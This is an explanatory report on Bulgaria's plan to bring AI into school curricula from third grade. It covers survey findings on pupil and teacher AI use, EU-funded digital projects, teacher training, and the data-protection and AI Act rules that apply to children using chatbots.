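Sixty-three schools took part. Fewer than one in five of the 210 respondents was a principal, and the others included accountants, secretaries and IT staff, although BNR reported the answers as coming from "210 school principals".

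Schools joined voluntarily. The researchers aimed for wide geographical coverage and got pupils from 25 of Bulgaria's 28 regions, but about 42 percent of the pupils came from the city of Sofia and the regions of Varna and Plovdiv. Afrikanov and Lenkova warn that the sample does not represent all Bulgarian schools and that committed schools and people may have been more likely to take part.

Coverage of the results left out that warning. Fakti.bg's *Близо 95% от българските ученици вече използват изкуствен интелект в образованието* called the survey the first national one and applied the 94.7 percent figure to Bulgarian pupils in general. If schools interested in AI were more likely to volunteer, the true national figure is probably somewhat lower.

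AI use is unlikely to be much lower among teenagers. In a separate survey from April 2025, teachers reported that more than 85 percent of pupils used digital assistants for homework and study, according to BNR's *AI helps personalise learning in Bulgarian schools* (2025). BNR calls that survey nationally representative but gives no sample size and identifies the organiser only as a leading educational institution for the creative industries. A Slovenian survey from the same spring found that most pupils aged 12 to 15 and most secondary students used generative AI, mainly for schoolwork, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Almost all teenagers in Slovenia already use AI*.

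### What pupils use AI for

The 94.7 percent includes many occasional users. The largest group, 47.0 percent of pupils, said they used AI for learning "sometimes", while 29.2 percent said they used it several times a week and 18.4 percent every day.

ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 88.5 percent of pupils, followed by Google's Gemini at 61.1 percent and the AI functions of the design program Canva at 33.1 percent. Only 10.6 percent used BgGPT, a free Bulgarian-language model that covers the vocabulary of Bulgarian syllabuses and comes from the Sofia research institute INSAIT.

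When the researchers asked pupils how AI had helped them most, about 22 percent of the meaningful answers were about explanations and understanding, and another 19 percent were about solving problems, particularly in mathematics and science. Summaries and research made up about 15 percent, and projects, presentations and homework made up another 15 percent or so.

Pupils use AI both to help them learn and to replace their own work. In an anonymous school questionnaire, 26.4 percent of pupils agreed that they used AI to do tasks in their place, and 37.4 percent used it to finish faster or with less effort. The real shares could be higher, because pupils may be reluctant to admit this even anonymously. In the focus groups, some pupils described photographing test questions and getting answers from AI during the test.

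Afrikanov and Lenkova found that daily users were the most inclined to let AI replace their own effort, averaging 3.56 out of 5, against 1.60 for pupils who never used AI for learning. Daily users also scored lowest on self-regulation, the ability to judge when to use AI and when to rely on oneself. These results overlap heavily because two of the three statements in the self-regulation score come from the replacement score, with the answers reversed. Pupils who never use AI will also naturally disagree with "I use AI to do tasks instead of me". The comparison suggests that heavy users hand over more work, but it can't show that frequent use weakens self-regulation or how it affects learning.

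### Do pupils check the answers?

Pupils in the survey averaged 4.12 out of 5 on what it calls critical AI literacy. The score combines their agreement with three statements, which say that they understand what AI is and how it works, that it can make mistakes, and that its information needs checking. The score does not show whether pupils check AI's answers, since a pupil could honestly agree with all three statements and still copy the first answer.

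The survey doesn't show how many pupils check AI's answers or how well they do it, because nobody gave them a text with a mistake to find. About a fifth of the meaningful answers to a question about worries mentioned errors and unreliable information, so some pupils do think about the problem. But pupils in the focus groups often preferred AI to a Google search because it saved time and combined the information for them, and checking every answer would use up much of the time saved.

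Vasil Kamburov, a twelfth-grader, told BNT that he used AI for presentations and homework. Asked whether he relied on it entirely or checked its information critically, he did not answer directly, saying that he used it as a tool to make his work better.

When asked where they had learned to use AI, 56.0 percent of pupils said on their own, 18.3 percent from friends, 16.6 percent from TikTok or YouTube and 6.5 percent from school or teachers. Сега used the last figure in its headline, *Само 6,5% от учениците са се научили как да ползват ИИ* (2026). More pupils than that may have been taught about AI at school, since 26.9 percent agreed in the same survey that they studied it specifically in at least one subject. A pupil could start using ChatGPT at home and have a lesson about it later.

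### What teachers do, and what worries them

Teachers use AI mostly to prepare lessons. Among those who gave a meaningful answer about their most frequent use, 39.1 percent mentioned creating tasks and exercises and 32.5 percent mentioned planning lessons and materials. Another 12.2 percent mentioned adapting work to different pupils, and 6.9 percent mentioned assessment and feedback.

Teachers are less confident when pupils are the ones using AI. Only 45.6 percent felt confident managing pupils' use of AI in class, and 49.1 percent said they showed pupils how to check AI content critically. The second figure is especially relevant to the plan because fact-checking is so prominent in the ombudsman's opinion.

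Сега reported a gap of 0.58 points between teachers' "high theoretical preparation" (4.20) and their use of AI in teaching (3.62). Teachers rated their own knowledge and were not tested on it. The gap is probably wider than 0.58, because the score for practice includes two statements about knowledge: that the teacher knows the risks of AI (4.47) and knows which tasks pupils should do without it (4.23). Without those two, the average for practice falls to about 3.4.

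Teachers with up to five years' experience reported more practice with AI than those with 21 or more years, with average scores of 3.83 and 3.39. Teachers with 21 or more years' experience were the largest group.

Other sources also suggest that teachers have tried AI but do not yet use it routinely. The World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia* reports that over 70 percent of Bulgarian teachers know of AI tools and about half have experimented with them. According to BNR, one in four teachers in the April 2025 survey did not use AI to prepare lessons, while more than half had already adapted their content and methods to it.

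The difficulty teachers named most often was having to check whether AI's output was reliable, followed by lack of time. In the focus groups, some teachers said they feared losing authority or looking incompetent in front of pupils who knew the technology better. These fears are awkward for a plan that casts teachers as "intellectual mentors". Pupils had noticed teachers handing out AI-generated tests without checking them, and had found mistakes in them.

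School managers had different fears. When asked about the main ethical risks, 57.1 percent named unsuitable content and risky conversations, and 50.0 percent named deepfakes and other manipulated images. Both are child protection concerns, which matter more the younger the pupils are, while much of the public argument is about homework.

### Does anyone know the rules?

The researchers asked all three groups about school rules on AI, in slightly different words, and got three very different pictures.

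| Group | Statement | Share who agreed or answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | The school has an official AI policy | 54.8% |
| Managers and administrative staff | The school has internal rules on using AI | 38.6% |
| Pupils | The school has rules on using AI for learning | 24.7% |

Oddly, teachers report a policy more often than the people who would normally write it. Some teachers may have been thinking of the ministry's non-binding guidelines or their school's general rules on computers. Among pupils, 21.8 percent said there were no rules and 53.5 percent were not sure. Rules that pupils have never heard of are unlikely to affect how they use AI for essays at home.

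Pupils most often proposed rules that would allow AI only with the teacher's permission or clear instructions, ban it in tests, and treat it as a helper that does not replace effort. They also wanted rules requiring pupils to check information and forbidding the misuse of images or personal data.

### Nine-year-olds are almost absent

The survey records pupils' ages, not their grades. Its youngest category, "under 12", contains 4.3 percent of the pupils, or about 430 children. Some may be in third or fourth grade, but the category also includes eleven-year-olds, who are usually in fifth.

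The headline figure of 94.7 percent therefore doesn't show how many primary pupils use AI for learning. The other 5.3 percent of pupils said they never used it for learning, and every child under 12 in the sample could be among them. That is very unlikely, but the published results have no separate figure for how often these children use AI. The April 2025 survey doesn't help either, since BNR describes its pupils as a generation born between 1995 and 2012, and this year's third-graders were born around 2017.

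Children under 12 averaged 3.88 for critical AI literacy, against 4.28 for seventeen-year-olds. Afrikanov and Lenkova conclude that schools should build critical habits early, before pupils get used to letting AI replace their effort. That may be right, but a one-time questionnaire can't show that third-grade lessons would build those habits. Some pupils in the focus groups thought instead that primary schools should not offer AI at all, so that small children could first develop basic thinking skills.

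About 540 of the teachers surveyed taught primary classes, and some of them also taught older pupils. Their average score for using AI in teaching was 3.43, compared with 3.48 in lower secondary and 3.71 in upper secondary. Because third grade is a primary year, the plan would start with the teachers who report using AI in teaching the least.

The survey also does not compare towns with villages. The World Bank describes pronounced gaps in digital and AI skills between urban and rural pupils, but it treats Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye together and gives no figure for Bulgaria alone.

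### Does it matter that the software industry ran the survey?

BASSCOM represents companies that could sell schools software, licences and training. The study was meant to help develop investment programmes, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Software Association Report Looks at Schools’ Readiness for AI* (2026), so its findings could influence public spending that benefits the industry. All the experts in the study's working group came from the BASSCOM community.

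There is little sign that this distorted the numbers. The lead researcher, Afrikanov, is from New Bulgarian University, and the report states its limits openly. Several of its recommendations, such as having pupils defend their work orally, would earn a software company nothing. Some figures differ slightly between chapters, which looks like careless editing. For example, the share of managers asking for centrally licensed or approved tools is 25.4 percent in one place and 28.9 percent in another.

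The industry's interest is more likely to affect which question is asked than what the answers are. Afrikanov and Lenkova argue that schools can no longer choose whether to deal with AI, only how to manage it. That is hard to dispute for sixteen-year-olds with ChatGPT on their phones, but whether third-graders should use AI in class is still an open question, and a sample made up mainly of teenagers can't settle it. Georgi Valchev made a similar argument to theirs at the presentation. Fakti.bg quotes him as saying that AI is already in use "with or without sanctions", and that failing to find the right ways to use it might do harm.

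### What teachers and pupils told public broadcasters

BNT's undated report on the plan says the changes are expected in "the next academic year", so the interviews probably took place between February 2026 and the summer.

Petinka Karcheva, the primary teacher who hoped for help with worksheets, said she has to support advanced, average and much slower learners at the same time. Using AI to make worksheets for each group would go only slightly beyond what teachers in the survey already do. The mathematics teacher Yulia Kyurkchieva was also in favour but did not expect AI to replace writing, drawing or calculating.

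BNT reported that pupils welcomed the plan, but the two it quoted were in twelfth grade and would have left school before any of it took effect. The report includes no third-graders or parents. The omission of parents matters because teachers and managers in the survey's focus groups described tension with parents who forbid their children to use AI.

Boris Mihaylov, who lectures on AI in early education at Plovdiv University, spoke to BNR in November 2025, before the ministry presented its plan. He wanted practical models, drawn from Bulgarian experience, that teachers could watch and copy. He also thought AI might help most by cutting paperwork. Ten months later, Georgi Valchev promised "models" very similar to the ones Mihaylov wanted.

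### Which recommendations does the plan follow?

The ministry presented the Vision in February 2026, while the survey was still open, and the final report is dated March. The ministry therefore can't have based the plan on the finished recommendations, although it may have known the early results. The table compares the main recommendations with what the ministry had publicly proposed or done by early December 2026.

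| Recommendation | The ministry's position |
|---|---|
| Set minimum expectations for AI literacy in each stage of school | The draft standard would do this |
| Issue national rules on permitted use, safety and age limits | Georgi Valchev said in summer 2026 that regulations were on the way, but none have appeared |
| Offer approved tools that work with school accounts | No list found |
| Create a bank of model tasks and assessments for each subject and stage | Partly met by the lesson platform of October 2026 |
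| Require a short written AI policy and a coordinator or team in every school | Not in public accounts of the plan |
| Monitor the effects and update the rules | Not in public accounts of the plan |

The survey's recommendations match the ministry's plans most closely on AI literacy. Сега reports that, besides the Vision and the curriculum changes, the ministry has proposed a draft framework for AI literacy in schools. The survey's recommendation on AI literacy also covers primary school, and includes checking whether information is reliable, working with sources, recognising manipulation and protecting personal data. It does not mention third grade or require young children to use a chatbot.

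Afrikanov and Lenkova put clear rules and school procedures first, practical help for teachers second, and monitoring third, though they accept that the three can overlap. The ministry instead started with what pupils should learn and has not yet published the rules. Rules are more urgent for a teenager who already uses ChatGPT every day, and a school could write its own in two or three pages without waiting for a new standard.

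## Who will train the teachers, supply the tools and pay?

Training, software and equipment cost far more than writing school rules. The largest known source of money for them is the ministry's project "Digital transformation of school education", worth just over 126 million euros. Two ministry directors, Filip Ivanov and Vladimir Stanchev, announced its launch on television in March 2026, about a month after the ministry presented the Vision.

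### Where the money comes from

The European Social Fund Plus, the EU's main fund for employment, skills and social inclusion, finances the project, according to Fakti's *MES launches large-scale project for over 120 million euros for artificial intelligence* (2026). The budget predates the Vision and appears as 246,473,970 leva in Изпълнителна агенция „Програма за образование“'s *Индикативна годишна работна програма за 2025 година* (2025), the July 2025 work plan of the agency that manages Bulgaria's EU education funds. That is 126.02 million euros at the official rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro, which Bulgaria has since adopted.

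The ministry was therefore planning this project before it proposed adding AI to the state educational standard, and either could go ahead without the other. Teachers might get new AI tools while the standard stays the same, or the minister might sign the amendment to Ordinance No. 5 while the project has other priorities.

The grant covers all eligible costs, and under the work plan the ministry receives it without competing for it. Schools and regional education offices may carry out parts of the project and spend some of the money. This probably suits small schools, which would struggle to write a better funding bid than a large school in Sofia.

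Bulgaria has roughly 700,000 school pupils, so the budget is about 180 euros per pupil over four years, or 45 euros a year. That could pay for a good deal of shared software and training, but the whole four-year budget would barely buy each child a cheap tablet.

It is hard to say when the four years began. The work plan scheduled the ministry to apply for the grant between January and March 2025. In November 2025 Krasimir Valchev, then minister, spoke of an "ongoing project", according to BTA. The two directors announced a launch in March 2026, and in June the ministry was still "planning to implement" the project, according to BNR's *We need rules in school, AI can imitate human expression well* (2026). These accounts may refer to different steps, such as the application, the contract and the first purchases.

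The start date matters because countries normally have to spend money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget by the end of 2029. Four years from March 2026 would run into 2030, so either the four-year period began earlier or the ministry will have to hurry the last phase.

### What the money is supposed to buy

The work plan has seven activities. The table sets them beside what ministers and officials have said about each.

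| Planned activity | What ministers and officials have added |
|---|---|
| Extend the ministry's cloud services and its "Digital Backpack" platform | Every pupil and teacher now has a single username for all ministry services |
| Develop and adapt digital lesson content | Pupils will get lesson units and self-tests to catch up on missed work |
| Bring automated processes and AI into schools | AI will help with paperwork, adapt content to each child and detect learning difficulties early |
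| Create a modern, secure learning environment with new equipment | The project will focus on cybersecurity and children's personal data |
| Train teachers | There will be a large-scale programme |
| Improve pupils' digital skills | Schools will run clubs for digital literacy and social skills |
| Run information campaigns on AI, media literacy and digital wellbeing | Nothing found |

The budget is a single total for all seven activities, so it doesn't show how much will go to teacher training. The officials have promised to introduce the tools in phases but have not given dates for individual tools.

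Most of the list concerns using AI to learn, but the draft standard would also require pupils to learn about AI. The clubs and campaigns might cover that, but a club reaches only the children who join. Children in an ordinary third-grade class would still depend on the syllabus and on a teacher who knows how to teach it.

A separate project in the same work plan may be just as useful. It sets aside about 85 million euros for competence-based teaching, which focuses on what pupils can do with their knowledge, including teacher training and modern tools for measuring pupils' results. The project's description doesn't mention AI, but the ministry could use the project to develop the assessment tasks that Delcheva found missing from the AI plan.

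### What happens when a pupil misses a week

The directors illustrated the planned system with the example of a pupil who misses a week of school. AI would analyse what the pupil had missed, then offer specific lesson units and self-tests. Fakti's account gives no further detail, so the following steps are a reconstruction of how such a system would probably work.

Suppose a fourth-grader has flu in the week when the class starts dividing by two-digit numbers.

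1. The teacher marks the child absent in the electronic gradebook, and the child's username links the absence to the right class.
2. The system looks up the topics that the teacher recorded for that week.
3. It matches each topic to a lesson unit in a digital library.
4. The child works through the unit at home and takes the self-test.
5. The system examines the answers and either offers another explanation or moves on to the next topic.
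6. Back at school, the teacher checks that the child can do the division on paper.

The first three steps need very little AI. A simple database search can list the topics taught on five dates and find the matching lessons. AI could contribute more at the fifth step. A child who gives 12 as the answer to 1,224 ÷ 12 has probably left out the zero in 102, and needs a different explanation from a child who doesn't know the twelve times table. An ordinary self-test would mark both children wrong and send them back to the same lesson.

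The system also depends on routine work. The second step fails if the teacher writes only "exercises" in the gradebook, and the third fails if nobody has made a good Bulgarian lesson on that topic. A sick nine-year-old also needs a device, an internet connection and quite possibly a parent's help, and children who miss school because of trouble at home may have none of these.

Detecting learning difficulties is harder, because the system has to infer from a child's data that something is wrong. In their World Bank report, Spasova and colleagues describe a pupil whose marks suddenly fall in several subjects while absences rise. An alert would prompt the school to offer counselling or extra help. Shkolo, a commercial electronic gradebook that more than 80 percent of Bulgarian schools use by some estimates, can already flag such pupils. The ministry will have to decide whether to build its own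 system or connect to the ones schools have.

Even a fairly accurate system would raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 pupils have a serious learning difficulty, a system that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the other pupils would produce 135 alerts, 95 of them mistaken. These mistakes would be tolerable if an alert only led a teacher to sit down with the child for ten minutes, but harmful if the school treated it as a diagnosis or put it on the child's permanent record. Profiling pupils like this also raises questions under EU law.

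### Would the AI be Bulgarian?

In November 2025 Krasimir Valchev said that Bulgaria would "sooner or later" develop its own closed AI model as part of the digital transformation project. He wanted it to generate lessons and exam materials and help with assessment and administration. BTA's account does not explain what "closed" means. It could mean that only people in the school system may use the model, or that whatever they type stays inside it, which would do more to protect children's privacy.

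BgGPT, the free model from the research institute INSAIT, is the obvious candidate for the basis of the ministry's model. Spasova and colleagues call it the first language model trained in Bulgarian and credit Galin Tsokov with promoting it in schools while he was minister. But Krasimir Valchev is not reported to have named it, and the directors' announcement in March, as Fakti reported it, did not include a Bulgarian model.

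INSAIT and the Sofia Tech Park are setting up an "AI Factory" around a supercomputer, a European project worth 90 million euros. According to Spasova and colleagues, its intended users include schools and other public institutions, so the ministry might be able to run a model there without buying the machines.

A national model would have to offer teachers something they can't already get from ChatGPT or Gemini. Better Bulgarian is a weaker advantage than it was in 2024, when the ministry's guidelines showed ChatGPT writing clumsily. Control is a stronger advantage, because the ministry could decide where the data go and keep the same version running for a whole school year, so that a lesson tested in October would still work in May. Lesson preparation would be a sensible first use, since a teacher can ask for twenty division problems without entering anything about a child.

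### The Intel lessons

Teachers can already use the lesson platform, sfi.mon.bg, which Georgi Valchev opened in October 2026. It has more than 100 lessons, projects and other resources from two programmes by the chipmaker Intel, according to News.bg's *В крак с модата* (2026). One, Skills for Innovation, covers robotics, programming, media literacy, the environment, and the humanities and social sciences. The other, AI for Youth, introduces data processing, language technology and computer vision (using software to interpret images).

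The materials are for grades three to twelve, the same range as the February plan. They include presentations, working files and teacher's guides, and schools can use them for projects or to create new subjects that combine several disciplines. Teachers log in for free with their ministry email or through their school's domain. Before the launch, 86 schools had tried the materials.

Teachers described ambitious projects at the launch. Eleventh-graders at a Sofia language school made digital visualisations of the April Uprising, the 1876 Bulgarian revolt against Ottoman rule, and studied microorganisms in water samples. Eighth- and ninth-graders in Pazardzhik combined philosophy, biology, mathematics and chemistry to create a handbook and an app on healthy calorie intake. Pupils in Plovdiv did a project called "Fake news?", which was the closest of these examples to the fact-checking that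 Delcheva wants.

News.bg doesn't identify any of its examples as coming from a primary class. The label "grades 3–12" doesn't show how many of the roughly 100 resources suit a nine-year-old. A third-grade teacher with forty minutes and no AI laboratory needs something closer to the Musala worksheet than to a project on water samples.

The lessons reached Bulgaria through a memorandum of cooperation between the ministry and Intel. No published terms have been found, so it is unclear how long the agreement lasts, whether the ministry pays anything, and whether schools could keep using the materials if Intel withdrew. The Centre for Creative Training, Intel's partner in Bulgaria, adapted the lessons for Bulgarian schools. Its manager is Dr Alexander Angelov, and an expert of the same name and title was in the working group for the BASSCOM survey by Afrikanov and Lenkova, which recommended a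 bank of model tasks. Some overlap is to be expected in a small country where few people know both software and schools, but it is still a good reason for the ministry to publish the agreement.

Georgi Valchev described the platform as a foundation from which teachers and pupils could find their own approach. He repeated the call he had made in Varna for a balance between technology and traditional teaching, this time citing schools' experience in the Covid pandemic. He hoped AI could in time adapt to each pupil's needs. According to Duma, he also called the platform an open system that the ministry would build on in the coming years.

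A call for balance is hard to act on. A third-grade teacher would learn more from an example, such as having pupils do the first ten division problems by hand before they use any software. The teacher's guides would be a natural place for such advice.

### Will training change what teachers do?

The directors promised a large-scale programme to train teachers in AI and digital tools, but no target for the number of teachers has been found, and it is unclear how many hours of training each would get. Georgi Valchev has said the ministry relies heavily on the National STEM Centre for additional training. The centre is in Sofia, so most teachers would presumably have to learn online or from local trainers.

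The quality of training was among the concerns Bulgaria's Ombudsman raised in an opinion. Training could become a formality in which teachers sit through a presentation, collect a certificate and go on teaching as before. Bulgarian experience gives some grounds for this worry. Spasova and colleagues note that rules from 2016 and 2019 already require teachers to have digital skills, but they still found an urgent need for more training in AI and digital skills. A study by DigitalEdu-SU at Sofia University, cited by BNR, concluded that teachers were not prepared for innovative teaching. Fewer than half of the teachers in the BASSCOM survey felt confident managing pupils' use of AI in class.

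A more useful course would have teachers practise tasks from their everyday work. A primary teacher could take an AI-generated worksheet with two wrong answers and one problem beyond the fourth-grade syllabus, find the faults, teach the corrected version and discuss it with a colleague a month later. The ministry could then compare how many faults teachers found before and after the course, instead of only counting certificates, which is easier and often tempting in large programmes.

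The competence-based teaching project would set up professional learning communities, in which teachers work on their methods together. These groups could supply the practical models that Boris Mihaylov wanted teachers to have.

Much of the training money could also be spent before anyone knows what fourth-graders must learn about AI, because Georgi Valchev does not expect new curricula before 2028, or 2027 at best. The ministry could start with skills needed under any syllabus, such as checking a chatbot's output and protecting pupils' data, and keep some of the budget for the new material.

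### Could the project widen the gap between schools?

Five months before Delcheva warned of a widening gap, Krasimir Valchev was much more optimistic. According to BTA, he said the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares education systems, had recognised Bulgaria's as one of the most digitalised, with no major gap between small and large schools or between rural and urban ones.

The World Bank report, by contrast, found that differences in infrastructure and digital literacy persisted and held back pupils in rural and marginalised communities, even though the state had distributed tens of thousands of devices and modernised networks widely. Spasova and colleagues drew on existing studies and interviews with experts and senior officials. They collected this evidence between April and June 2025, although the report's copyright notice is dated 2024. The newer BASSCOM survey has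 no figures showing whether the gap has narrowed since.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A village school with an electronic gradebook and a set of laptops can count as digitalised even if its pupils have no computer at home and little practice in using one. Tens of thousands of devices are also far too few for 700,000 pupils to have one each, and the computer modelling syllabuses already call for a separate workplace for every child. Internet connections also matter more once pupils use AI themselves. A teacher can prepare a worksheet at home on a slow connection, but twenty-five children opening an online tool at once need a network that can handle the load.

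Free catch-up lessons for a fourth-grader who misses school could either reduce inequality or increase it. They would help most if the child's parents can't afford a private tutor. But if that child has no device at home, better-off classmates would have both a tutor and the software. Ivanov's answer to complaints about difficult access was the single username, which solves the problem of logging in but doesn't help children without a device.

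The phased introduction carries a similar risk. The four schools News.bg describes in its coverage of the platform's launch are in Sofia, Haskovo, Plovdiv and Pazardzhik, all regional capitals. Enthusiastic city schools are convenient for pilots because they have the staff and equipment to cope with faulty early versions. If they also get each finished tool first, their advantage over village schools will grow. The ministry could reserve some pilot places for village schools, where it would also learn early on whether a tool works over a poor connection.

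### Who pays in the fifth year?

Large investments in schools often go wrong when equipment breaks and nobody has a budget for repairs. Delcheva asked for adequate infrastructure, and to be adequate it must still work in 2031. Spasova and colleagues found that long-term funding was missing and recommended that the state secure it.

Equipment costs are modest for one school, but they recur. A school that buys 25 tablets at 300 euros each spends 7,500 euros. If the tablets last five years, it needs to set aside 1,500 euros a year to replace them, before paying for repairs or software licences. A small municipality may not have that money, and an EU grant that ends after four years will not cover the replacements.

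Georgi Valchev's remarks at the platform's launch partly support the critics. He said the STEM rooms already created in Bulgarian schools had to be filled with content, and Duma quotes him as hoping the new materials would help give them a purpose. The state had evidently equipped rooms before it had enough lessons to teach in them. The platform is a reasonable way to fix this, and starting with free lessons for existing rooms is better than buying more equipment.

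The OECD's final evaluation (2025) of an earlier Bulgarian project, "Equal Access to School Education in Times of Crisis", gives the ministry a precedent for having such projects evaluated from outside. An evaluation of the new project would be most useful if it began before the tools arrive, by recording how well absent pupils catch up now. Without that record, the ministry could report in 2030 how many children had opened a catch-up lesson, but not whether they caught up any faster than before.

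## May a nine-year-old use a chatbot in class?

EU data protection law, the EU's AI Act and the ministry's guidelines set no minimum age for using a chatbot in class. Whether a third-grader may use one directly depends on the provider's terms and on whether the school can lawfully let the provider handle the child's data. OpenAI's terms don't allow third-graders to use ChatGPT themselves, though a teacher may use it in front of the class. Google has published conflicting minimum ages for using Gemini with a school account.

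### UNESCO's advice on age 13

In its September 2023 *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, advises governments to set a minimum age of at least 13 for "independent conversations" with chatbots. That limit clearly covers a child chatting alone at home, but not a class watching its teacher question a chatbot. It is less clear whether it covers a nine-year-old who types while an adult reads along.

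Publicity for the guidance made its advice sound broader than it is. UNESCO's press text presents 13 as an age limit for AI tools in the classroom, in the copy reproduced by the GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* simplifies the advice in a similar way. Taken literally, that limit would stop a third-grade teacher from even demonstrating a chatbot, which the guidance doesn't propose.

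The advice does not bind Bulgaria, but it matters for the draft standard because Ombudsman Velislava Delcheva considered the draft largely in line with UNESCO's guidance. That judgement would be hard to defend if the final text expected nine-year-olds to chat with an AI tool on their own.

### What the chatbot companies allow

Pupils in the BASSCOM survey used ChatGPT and Gemini more than any other chatbots. OpenAI states on its help page *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and that users aged 13 to 18 need a parent's consent. Teachers may use ChatGPT in teaching younger children, but an adult must conduct the interaction.

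OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the contract for individual users, has a slightly different age rule. It requires users to be at least 13 or the minimum age at which their country lets them consent, probably 14 in Bulgaria. Users under 18 also need a parent's permission. These terms don't cover OpenAI's business products, so a school or ministry that bought one would need to check a separate contract.

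Google's rules depend on the type of account. Bulgarians must be at least 16 to manage their own personal account. Parents elsewhere can give a younger child access to Gemini through a supervised account, but Google doesn't offer this access in the European Economic Area, which includes Bulgaria.

School accounts are difficult because Google's pages give conflicting age rules. In June 2025 Google opened Gemini to education accounts of all ages, according to *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025). It promised that nobody would review pupils' data or use it to train AI models, and it applied stricter content rules to users under 18. But Google's help page *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* still gives 13, or the applicable national age, as the minimum for both personal and school accounts.

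| Account | Age rule | Can a nine-year-old in Bulgaria use it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual account | 13 or the national minimum, with a parent's permission under 18 | No, an adult must conduct the interaction |
| Gemini, personal account | 16 to manage a Google account in Bulgaria | No |
| Gemini, account supervised by a parent | Open to under-13s in some countries | No, Google doesn't offer it in Bulgaria |
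| Gemini, school account | All ages in the 2025 announcement, 13 or the national age on the help page | Unclear |

The help page may be out of date, but a principal shouldn't have to guess. The school's administrator decides whether to turn on Gemini, and so is the right person to get the age rule from Google in writing beforehand.

Children can also get around the account rules by using some of Gemini's features in a web browser without signing in. Schools should avoid this because, although a child would not give Google a name, they would lose the extra content filters that Google applies to signed-in minors.

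### Bulgaria's age of digital consent is 14

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, such as a pupil's name or an essay saved under the pupil's account.

When an online service relies on consent to handle a child's data, the GDPR by default lets children consent alone from 16 and requires a parent's consent for anyone younger, according to *Член 8 GDPR*, a copy of the article in Bulgarian and English. Countries may lower the age to 13. Bulgaria chose 14, according to CMS's *Bulgaria implements GDPR into Personal Data Protection Act*, a law firm's summary.

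The rule is in Article 25в of the Bulgarian act. A company that breaks it risks a fine on the lower of the GDPR's two scales, according to Eduverse's *Bulgaria — Закон за защита на личните данни (ЗЗЛД)*, a guide for education technology. That scale goes up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Bulgaria's age of digital consent, 14, does not by itself bar younger pupils from using chatbots in class. It matters only when a service relies on consent, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Children's data and parental consent* (2023), and schools usually rely on another legal basis. Under the same GDPR, Estonian schools normally handle personal data as part of a public task, according to the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate's *Rakenduste kasutamine haridusasutuste töös* (2026). A Bulgarian school keeps a gradebook on much the same basis,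 without asking each parent for consent.

A school that uses pupils' data for a public task still needs a definite purpose, and it may use only the data that the purpose requires. The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate tells schools that they will generally need a data processing contract with any company that handles pupils' data on their behalf. It also tells them to find out what an app collects automatically, such as the device's internet address and usage statistics, which can be personal data even if no child types a name.

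The school's case would be stronger if the new standard required fourth-graders to use an AI tool, because the school could then cite an official duty. If pupils only have to explain that AI can be wrong, it is much harder to argue that the school needs to send any child's data to a company.

A signed permission slip wouldn't settle the matter, though many schools will be tempted to rely on one. It wouldn't change OpenAI's rule for under-13s, and it would be weak consent under the GDPR if children whose parents refused had to leave the lesson. Schools should still tell parents which tools they use, but without making them responsible for the choice.

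Mistakes with pupils' data would be hard to undo. According to CMS, an organisation that discovers it has handled personal data without legal grounds has one month to return or destroy the data. A teacher who pasted 25 pupils' names and reading problems into a personal chatbot account could delete the chat, but would have little way of checking what the company had kept. Complaints would go to the Commission for Personal Data Protection, which Linklaters' *Data Protected Bulgaria* names as the national regulator.

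### What the AI Act covers in schools

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It lists four uses in education as high-risk:

- **Admission.** Software decides who gets into a school, or which school a pupil is assigned to.
- **Evaluating learning outcomes.** Software marks an essay, for example. This also covers evaluation that steers what the pupil learns next.
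- **Placement.** Software assesses what level of education a person should receive or have access to.
- **Monitoring tests.** Software looks for cheating, for example by flagging a pupil who keeps looking away from the screen.

Education is a heading in the Act's list of high-risk uses, but only the uses named under that heading are high-risk. A chatbot that explains fractions or writes a worksheet isn't one of them. According to the Bulgarian Ombudsman, Delcheva's April opinion described the Act as identifying education as a high-risk sector, a common and understandable shorthand.

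A teacher who believed the shorthand might give up a harmless worksheet generator, or assume that any AI sold to schools had passed a strict EU check. The second mistake is worse, because the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether an ordinary chatbot is suitable for nine-year-olds.

The ministry's planned catch-up system, which would give absent pupils self-tests and choose lessons for them, could fall under the second item on the list, since the test results would steer their learning. The Act lets a supplier argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory job. This exception doesn't apply to any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their characteristics or behaviour from their data.

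The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that analyzed third-graders' faces on camera to detect boredom would break this ban. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from physical signals, such as faces and voices, so software that detects a sad tone in a written story is probably not covered.

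In its 2024 guidelines, the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science reassured teachers that AI couldn't interpret gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice with human subtlety. That limitation doesn't prevent a company from selling a camera that tries to interpret them. Poor accuracy would be another reason to keep such a camera out of a classroom, but the ban applies however accurate the camera is.

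### The dates have changed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans and the duty to ensure AI literacy among staff took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Children and Education's *Vejledning om lovlig brug af kunstig intelligens for uddannelsesinstitutionerne* (2025), a legal guide for schools. Most of the rest was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

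On 27 July, less than a week before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including the four in education, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

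Guides written before the amendment can therefore mislead. The ministry's 2024 guidelines refer teachers to the European Commission's ethical guidelines on AI for educators. The Commission published a newer edition, *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data*, in 2026, but it completed the manuscript in November 2025, eight months before the dates changed.

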